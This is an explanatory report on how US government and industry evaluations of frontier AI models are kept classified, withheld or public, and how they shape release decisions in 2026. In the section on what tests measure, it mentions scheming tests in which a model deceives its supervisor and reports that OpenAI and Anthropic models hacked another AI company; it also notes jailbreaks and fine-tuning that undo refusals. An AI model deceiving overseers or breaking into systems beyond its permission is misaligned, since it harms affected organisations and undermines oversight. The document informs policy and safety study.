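# Classified and public evaluation of AI models, and how each affects release decisions

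## Evaluations, levels of secrecy and release decisions

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections against misuse hold. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) run such tests before and after release, and so do governments and independent organisations. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count 30 models that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, assessed from 2023 to 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs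 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (The centre has since taken the name that heads NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the documents of mid-2026 use the old one.)

Some results of AI model evaluations are public, while others are shared only with the developer, a regulator, or officials with security clearances. Secrecy matters because an evaluation can lead someone to hold a model back, and outsiders can judge that decision only on the evidence they can see. The issue became a public dispute in the United States in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-making and code-breaking agency, the lead role in a classified test of models' hacking abilities.

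### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous capabilities are used to estimate how much a model could add to someone's power to do serious harm. One example is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) treats WMDP scores as one indicator of harmful capability. A high score does not prove that a novice with the model could build anything, but testers can use it to decide what to examine more closely.

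Safeguard evaluations test the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The tester sends harmful requests, counts the refusals, and then tries jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to comply anyway. Alibaba reported a very simple evaluation of this kind, in which its Qwen-2 model complied with few requests involving crime, fraud, pornography or breaches of privacy. Bowen and colleagues call that evaluation cursory.

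Evaluations also test behaviour, meaning what a model does when it has room to choose. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, specialises in scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a typical test, the tester gives the model a task and an opportunity to deceive its supervisor, then watches what it does. For hacking, a capability test shows whether a model can break into a company's network, while a behaviour test shows whether it will do so when it should not. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then confirmed three such break-ins by its own models.

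The classified test in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers only advanced cyber capabilities. An official who has only that result does not know how well the model's safeguards hold or how the model behaves when it is not being observed.

### Before and after safeguards

A developer can test the same model with its safeguards removed and again with them in place, which Bowen and colleagues call pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations. Testing without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access. Such access is a realistic risk because people keep finding new jailbreaks, customers can sometimes undo a model's refusals by retraining it through the developer's own fine-tuning service, and a thief might steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Testing with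 safeguards estimates what a malicious customer could get out of the ordinary product.

Put together, the two results support quite different decisions:

- If the model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, the developer can probably release it in any form, including as open weights that anyone may download and run.
- If it has no dangerous capabilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe. The developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model.
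- If it has dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled interface on its own servers. It should not release the weights, and it has to protect them from theft.
- If it has dangerous capabilities and refuses poorly, the developer should not deploy it at all until the safeguards improve.

Anyone who sees only one of the two results can therefore badly misjudge the risk. A model that refuses every harmful request in a published test could still be very dangerous if stolen, while one with an alarming capability score may be fairly safe to release. Both results are also lower bounds on the harm, since testers may not draw out everything a model can do and cannot try every jailbreak.

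Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may never exist unless they build one separately. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's cyber tests of models "without guardrails" still ran into refusals, which leaves the models' real abilities unclear. They also found that government and independent evaluators mostly worked with versions that had safeguards. By May 2026, according to NIST, developers were frequently giving models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI.

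(Testing before and after *safeguards* is a separate matter from testing before and after *release*, though "pre-mitigation" and "pre-deployment" sound alike. A tester can perfectly well examine a stripped model a year after its launch.)

### Five levels of secrecy

Public findings are the least secret. They include system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models), UK AISI papers, and CAISI assessments posted on the web. Anyone may read and repeat them without risk.

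Withheld information is unclassified information that its holder has chosen not to publish. The holder decides case by case who may see it. Much of a company's internal testing is withheld, and in 2026 some of CAISI's work was too. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent by the Office of Senator Budd to two White House officials in June, concerns reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that CAISI was expected to go on testing and working with other agencies. The halt was partial or temporary, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. A person who leaks withheld material may lose a job or be sued for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, but the leak does not in itself breach the classification rules.

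A confidential filing is a report that a developer gives to a regulator but not to the public. Bowen and colleagues recommend such filings for detailed methods and results that are too sensitive to publish. They cite the second draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which contained a "Model Report" comparing a model's risks with and without its safeguards. The duty of confidentiality falls mainly on the regulator's staff, and the penalty for breaching it depends on the law that governs the filing. The developer can normally publish its own report.

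Classification is a formal status, and in the United States most of its rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if all of these hold:

- the government owns it, controls it, or produced it (or had it produced);
- it falls into a listed category, such as cryptology or the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security;
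- the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

Information is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its disclosure is expected to cause. An ordinary confidential filing does not have this classification. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it. Officials and contractors who disclose it can face sanctions from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, as well as civil and criminal penalties. Presidents have built this system largely by executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) cites repeated, nonbinding Supreme Court remarks that the power to classify comes primarily from the Constitution and needs no explicit grant from Congress.

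Under the condition about ownership, the government can classify the NSA's score for a model, but ordinarily not a score that the developer obtains by running its own test on its own model. One model can therefore have both a public system card and a classified assessment, and the two could conflict without any outsider knowing.

A compartment is a narrower subdivision of classified information, closed even to people with the right clearance unless officials have admitted them by name. The 2009 White House order has a formal version, the "special access program". A few top officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one if they find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal rules cannot protect it. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency may admit only the director from the office that oversees classification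 across the government. Disclosure carries the same sanctions as for any other classified information, although a leak is presumably easier to trace with so few readers.

### Secret is not the same as classified

People often call anything that isn't public "secret", and much of the 2026 dispute came from that loose usage. Executive Order 14409 called for the classified benchmarking process and, separately, a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the threshold at which a model falls under the order as classified too. The order's wording is a little less clear on that point, but it plainly does not call the framework classified.

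The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that this left the public and much of the industry without the list of trusted partners, the organisations that get covered models before a wider release. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

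The critics mostly sought information about the programme rather than the benchmark itself. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes one who accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions of this sort are "textbook public records". On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to enforce a similar request, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

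Classifying a document imposes duties that withholding an unclassified one does not. Under the White House order of 2009, officials who classify a document must mark it with their name or identifier, cite a reason, and set a date for declassification. The default period is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, while AI models go out of date in months. Officials may not classify anything to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and people with authorised access can challenge the marking. None of these rules apply to an unclassified document that the White House withholds. People can request such a document under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts properly classified material, so a request for the NSA's benchmark would very likely fail. Officials can also classify a document after someone requests it, but only one document at a time and with a senior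 official personally involved.

### From a finding to a decision

The least restrictive decision is full release, through the developer's servers or as open weights. A developer can instead release a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the company shared it with 50 organisations to find and patch flaws in their software, and the White House opposed adding another 70. Restricted release can also delay a wider launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to entities that the government had vetted. The wider launch followed on July 9.

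An evaluation can also lead to added safeguards or to withdrawal. In June 2026, the US government effectively took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Withdrawal works only while the model runs on the developer's servers, since nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

The company that built a model, or the government, may use it even when the public cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Outsiders hear much less about decisions on internal use than about decisions on public release, though both can rest on the same evaluations.

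Who takes part in the decision depends a good deal on who did the testing:

| Who finds | Who hears of it | Who decides on release | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testers | Its managers, and the public if the system card covers it | The developer | Employees, and readers of the system card |
| An independent evaluator | The developer, and the public if the contract allows | The developer | The evaluator, within its contract |
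| CAISI | The developer and other agencies | The developer | The developer, and outsiders if CAISI publishes |
| The NSA | Cleared officials, and the developer "as appropriate" | Formally the developer | Cleared officials, and the developer if it knows |

The director of the NSA decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of this assessment and may never learn the result. A commenter under *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* observed that most staff at AI companies have no clearance. Even if a developer learns the result, then, the engineers who would have to fix a problem might not be allowed to read what it is.

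The word "formally" matters in that row too. The White House order of June 2026 disclaims any power to require a licence before release, which leaves the choice with the developer. But the government has other powers, and it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over real outcomes. That seems fair as a description of CAISI, whose agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", but it is hard to reconcile with the wider government's actions in June.

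Objecting is harder than it appears from the table. A cleared official who challenges a classification marking disputes only the finding's secrecy, which leaves the finding itself in place. The June order gives no one, including developers, a right they could enforce against the government in court.

Advocates of secret testing and advocates of public testing disagree on four questions. The first is which details would really help an attacker and which would mainly help customers, researchers and other governments protect themselves. The second is whether secret or public evidence makes officials and companies more likely to stop a dangerous release and less likely to stop a harmless one. The third is who outside the deciding body can check that it read the evidence correctly. The fourth is how secrecy affects the race between developers, each of which has to guess how far along its rivals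 are and how careful they are being.

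## How the US government tests commercial models in secret

The US government began testing unreleased commercial models by agreement with their developers, nearly two years before Executive Order 14409. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave NIST, the institute's parent body, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and that some frontier developers had not signed one.

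The office also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies. According to NIST, evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests and send comments through the taskforce. Defence and intelligence staff could therefore take part in civilian testing before the NSA got its own test.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards, and research. The developers take part voluntarily, and they also voluntarily supply models that have reduced safeguards.

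Some of the terms are unclear. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the three deals as renegotiated. NIST's announcement seems more likely to mean that the older partnerships were renegotiated, in which case Anthropic and OpenAI also have new terms, revised to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW also reports that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, so some of the work may well happen on ordinary computers.

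A classified environment is a room, network or facility where people with security clearances may handle classified material. Testers there can give a model problems that they could never put on a company's server, such as a software flaw known to an intelligence agency but not to its adversaries. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists had already tested models in such settings. According to its NIST page, CAISI's job is to lead *unclassified* evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to work with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others on methods and tests. Most likely, CAISI runs the unclassified tests and other agencies supply the classified material.

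NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, which is not a count of models. In its announcement, it named no unreleased model, reported no scores and mentioned no release that changed because of a test. The figure shows that companies were cooperating, but it is weak evidence about whether the cooperation made any model safer.

Industry groups welcomed the agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance told Nextgov/FCW that they reinforced CAISI's role as "the right institutional home" for evaluation. Four weeks later, Trump gave the classified cyber benchmark to the NSA.

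### Section 3 of the order, step by step

On June 2, Trump signed a milder version of the order that the White House had dropped about two weeks earlier after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. An earlier outline included a request for 90 days' access to developers' models, while the final text provides for up to 30 days.

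Section 3 gave three officials until August 1 to set up the system. They are the Treasury secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult several others, including the commerce secretary acting through the director of NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent body, therefore has only an advisory role. Defense One reported that the initial draft did not mention NIST's director.

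The officials' first task is to develop and maintain "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers score the same way for every model so they can compare results. The White House order doesn't specify the tasks or much else that affects a score, such as how many attempts a model gets, which hacking tools it may use, and whether its safeguards are on. Two competent teams could therefore easily get different scores for the same model. The order also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service finds the resources and technical roles for benchmarking unclear.

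The next step is to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Read strictly, the order's wording here covers only where the threshold lies, not who decides whether an individual model meets it, but readers usually infer that the director does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this combination because the official who sets the standard also applies it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch an error.

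Federal agencies typically publish a proposed standard and invite comments on it. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that classified criteria do not go through this process, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet them.

The developer's consent comes in only at the next stage. Just Security finds the word "voluntary" twice in the order, once for the framework and once for a clearinghouse on software flaws. Neither use applies to the benchmark. The NSA can presumably benchmark any model it can get hold of, and for one that is already on sale, or whose weights anyone can download, it hardly needs the developer's help. It does need help with an unreleased model, and the framework is the means of getting it. Under the framework, a developer can:

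- ask the government to determine whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days of access apply to *covered* models, but officials can hardly tell whether an unreleased model is covered until someone has tested it. The benchmarking may therefore take place before the 30 days begin, on terms the order leaves to the framework.

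The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limits on use are particularly important because the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign computer systems, and a model that crosses the threshold would be good at that. Developers that take part may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and earlier attempts to break it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The more of this material the government holds, the more attractive its systems become to thieves. Foreign developers face a further problem, according to Ropes & Gray, because their home governments may not like them handing a model to an American intelligence agency.

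The order gives a purpose for choosing trusted partners (secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure) but no criteria. Section 2 may indicate who could be chosen. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These organisations are very different from the large technology companies that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the order does not specify which kind would have priority.

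### The clause on licensing

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause stating that the section itself creates no licensing power. Defense One reports this as a ban on licensing and preclearance, which is stronger than the text. A later clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt.

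The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the signing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every other developer could see what might happen to a company that refused a request. Its best example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI wrote on June 26 that it was releasing first as a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, the administration was reported to have given the company a "green light" for the broad launch.

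This is good evidence that a company changed its release plans because officials asked, but weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until August. The government influenced GPT-5.6 through informal requests and existing powers, and it would presumably have kept both without a framework.

### What the 30 days come before

Many reports place the 30 days before a model's public release. Forlini does so, and Defense One writes of "pre-public access". In the order, the period runs before developers plan to release their models "to other trusted partners". Ropes & Gray and the Congressional Research Service both have this right. (The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner too.)

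GPT-5.6 illustrates the difference. OpenAI released the model to selected partners on June 26 and to everyone on July 9. If the order's full window had applied, officials could have had the model from May 27, 30 days before the partners and 43 days before the public. Under the mistaken reading, they would have received it on June 9, only 17 days before the partners.

The misreading also leaves out a stage in which chosen companies have a model that their competitors and the public lack. The order does not limit how long that stage lasts or require the developer to release the model publicly afterwards. The 30 days are not a minimum either, so a developer that gives the government five days complies with the order.

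### The framework of August 2026

Unlike the benchmarks, the framework is apparently unclassified, but the order does not require anyone to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out. Officials have confirmed very little. On August 3 one told reporters that the framework was complete and that talks with industry about next steps had begun. The official gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The document presumably covers what the order required: how a developer asks for a determination, the conditions on government access, and the selection of partners. Any other information comes from reports, most of which rely on unnamed people.

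Reports do not quite agree on who had read the framework by early August. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that, on the morning of August 4, those three companies and Meta had not yet seen its details and were due to be briefed by the White House that day. The reports could both be true if the final text differed from the draft. But Forlini described that day's meeting as a review of "the current draft" and could not tell whether the document was final, a day after the official had called it complete.

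The meeting is better documented. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Axios learned that the talks were at staff level and that open-source models came up, though its sources would not elaborate. More detail would have been useful, because open models are the hardest case for a staged process like this one. Any partner with an early copy of the weights could leak them.

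Semafor expected the framework's contents to mirror the evaluations already under way. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of models' offensive cyber capabilities before wide release. If Semafor was right, the best guide to the framework is what the government had already done that summer. It worked with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. Google announced on July 21 that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Anthropic promised new pre-release testing and more information sharing with the government in *Redeploying Fable 5*, its account of the model's return to the market.

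Companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. A smaller developer could not easily tell what it would have to hand over, how long the process would take, or whether a rival might be among the partners that received its model early. Fortune reported critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

Axios also could not establish whether any allied governments would qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. Conner's list of open questions in October still included whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a good deal to UK AISI, which depends on developers being willing to give it their models.

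On the day of the briefing, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported complaints from Senate Democrats about the administration's lack of clarity. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information about the framework.

The order's other voluntary scheme, the clearinghouse, is called Gold Eagle. It deals with flaws in software, not in AI models. The Treasury set it up with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and AI companies and infrastructure operators can join. Its job is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm those found, and decide which patches should go out first. It is relevant to model testing because trusted partners could use a covered model to find many flaws quickly, and those flaws need to be fixed before attackers find them too. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for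 the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Changes in the autumn

CAISI's part of the system was shrinking while the NSA's took shape. Gizmodo had described a fight inside the White House in June over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. The instruction to stop publishing was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It had no permanent leader, since one director had lost the job within days in April and the next had resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

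Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more funding would do little for people outside the White House if the results stayed there.

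In late November, CAISI's website still carried an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June. The visible work concerns Chinese models, probably because CAISI doesn't need their developers' cooperation. Anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights, so CAISI can test it without an agreement and owes the developer no confidentiality. To test an unreleased American model, CAISI depends on the developer's cooperation, which it could easily lose by publishing an embarrassing result.

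In September Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The pact is separate from the framework, and there is no sign that it changed section 3 of the order.

The main reporting on the framework dates from August to October and does not establish whether the later flagship models GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 went through the review. Developers may mention a government test in their system cards, but the order does not require them or the NSA to announce one, so the lack of a mention is not evidence that a model went unreviewed.

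### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American developer finishes a model called Heron in January 2027 and wants to sell it that spring. The company attended the August briefing and has read the framework.

In January the company's own testers find that Heron can break into well-defended networks, and nobody outside the company knows. The order does not require the company to file or publish anything about the risk, though other laws may.

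In February the company asks the government whether Heron is covered, because it does not know the threshold. It provides a version without safeguards, and NSA staff run the benchmark. CAISI may test Heron separately under its own agreement, and might look at biology and chemistry as well as hacking. Officials from several agencies now know how capable the model is, but the public and rival companies know nothing. The order does not require the government to notify Congress, although the intelligence committees, which oversee the NSA, could ask about Heron in a closed session if they had heard of it.

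On March 1 the NSA's director designates Heron as a covered frontier model. In practice officials would have to tell the company about the designation, since the 30 days of access depend on it, but they could withhold the score and the reasons. The government then examines Heron until March 31. A rival might notice the delay, but only if the company had promised a launch date.

The trusted partners get Heron on March 31, which is probably when a competitor will first learn anything about it. Some of the companies that run the world's computing infrastructure also build frontier models. For example, Anthropic names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos in cyber defence. Such a partner may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but its engineers will soon have a fair idea of how good Heron is, while a small laboratory that isn't a partner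 will not.

The company decides whether to tell the public anything on March 31. It could announce a limited preview, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the government's request but did not name the partners, though OpenAI shared their participation with officials. Most members of Congress would learn about Heron from the company's blog post, like the rest of the public.

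In mid-April the company opens Heron to all its customers and publishes a system card. The company may mention in the card that the government tested the model, but it cannot lawfully include a classified score. Customers therefore cannot tell whether Heron barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it. A researcher who gets a worrying result from a public cyber test cannot compare it with the NSA's.

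The process could also end in March, if officials privately warned the company that Heron was too dangerous and the company shelved it. The company would then give the model to no partners and publish no system card, and a rival training a similar model would get no warning. The order doesn't require anyone to report a cancelled release to the public or to Congress.

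## How defence and intelligence agencies test the models they use

Defence and intelligence agencies also buy AI models for their own use. For these models, the release decision is whether to put them on the government's classified networks, where analysts, planners and commanders will use them. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 does not cover that decision.

The Pentagon has been adding models quickly. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for work on national security missions. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). CAISI's agreements of the same month are separate and concern testing. At the end of August the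 Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to an internal portal that already offered Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT's approval, which covered only unclassified work, came after "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

### From the company's servers to a classified network

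Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so staff can't use a model through a company's website. Someone has to install a copy on computers approved for classified data. Security specialists then check the whole installation, including its servers, user accounts, logs and links to other systems, against a list of required protections. The Pentagon calls its version of this process the Risk Management Framework.

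At the end of the process, a named "authorizing official" reads the assessment and decides whether to sign an authorization to operate. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk, and may attach conditions or an expiry date. The director of the NSA also has a role, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* describes as "National Manager" for the cybersecurity of national security systems, roughly the government's systems for intelligence, military command and weapons.

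An authorization to operate mainly covers security. A secure model can still give wrong answers, so the agency also needs to test its performance. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical requirements. In operational testing, people like its intended users try to do their jobs with it under realistic conditions.

The two can give very different results. Suppose engineers test a model that searches satellite images for missile launchers by showing it 5,000 launchers and 5,000 ordinary trucks. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the trucks, so about 98% of its alerts are correct. In the field there might be only 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles. At the same error rates, the model would flag 95 launchers and 198 trucks, so only about a third of its alerts would be correct. An operational test should reveal this problem and whether tired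 analysts stop checking the alerts. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says surveys are often the only way to measure these.

General-purpose models are harder to test than an image classifier, because users can ask them almost anything. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems and that the methods are still emerging. An agency can test a model on the tasks it has planned, but staff will soon find others. A new version of the model may also behave differently on tasks for which the old one passed testing.

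A model that becomes part of a weapon may need further approval. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Some weapons need a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo this review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had granted waivers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive doesn't set specific test protocols for AI.

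### The rules at the end of 2026

President Biden set the previous rules in October 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It directed the NSA to develop fast classified tests of models' offensive cyber capabilities, an early version of the task that Executive Order 14409 later gave the agency. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules for the government's own use of AI.

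On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, which the Biden administration wrote to fulfil a section of NSM-25. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| | 2024 framework (rescinded) | NSPM-11 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A specific list, including removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons | No such list, but a ban on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
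| Testing | A risk assessment and realistic testing before "high-impact" uses | "Rigorous" testing of the systems that agencies adopt, with methods to follow |
| Waivers | An agency's chief AI officer could waive the minimum safety practices | Agency heads can waive the duty to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies |
| Inventories | A yearly list of high-impact uses | None in the memorandum, though a later policy must contain reporting requirements |

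The 2024 list of prohibited uses also barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained people oversaw it. NSPM-11 has no direct equivalent. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The White House defends the change by saying that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI and left the military dependent on single vendors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since required testing takes time whether or not it reveals a problem.

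NSPM-11 left most of the detail to other documents. By September 3, officials were to produce a policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a new version of Directive 3000.09. By October 3, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA's director) and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard test methods for White House review. It is unclear from the public record whether officials met these deadlines, so the detailed rules in force may already differ from the published ones.

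The policy on national security systems could bring back much of what Trump rescinded. NSPM-11 calls for as much consistency as is appropriate with M-25-21, the White House budget office's AI rules for other government systems. Those rules require testing before high-impact uses. In the meantime, some older Pentagon policies remain, including a 2022 plan for "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

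The Pentagon also issued its own AI strategy in January 2026, which prioritises speed. The strategy aims to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive the department's internal rules where no statute requires them. Thirty days is enough to rerun automated tests, but a proper operational test of a model in several jobs would probably take longer.

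A related January policy required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Although the dispute was about permitted uses rather than a failed test, it created a lot of testing work, because a replacement model makes different mistakes and someone has to check it on each job. Under NSPM-11, agencies can still get a waiver of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements" with a company whose other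 contracts they must end.

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should make test results more reliable, since staff will use the same model that testers examined. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot withdraw or repair the military's copy without approval, whereas it could do so with a commercial model on its own servers.

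### What the public can see

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it lacked an independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions, according to CBS News. The office's annual reports are public and describe individual programmes. The report for fiscal 2025 has ten department-wide entries, including the F-35 fighter, health records and encryption keys, but none named for a language model. This is partly because the fiscal year ended in September 2025, and partly because the office mainly oversees tests of weapons and other large programmes.

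In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and an end to its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and improve efficiency. Staffing was back up to 45 positions by September 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

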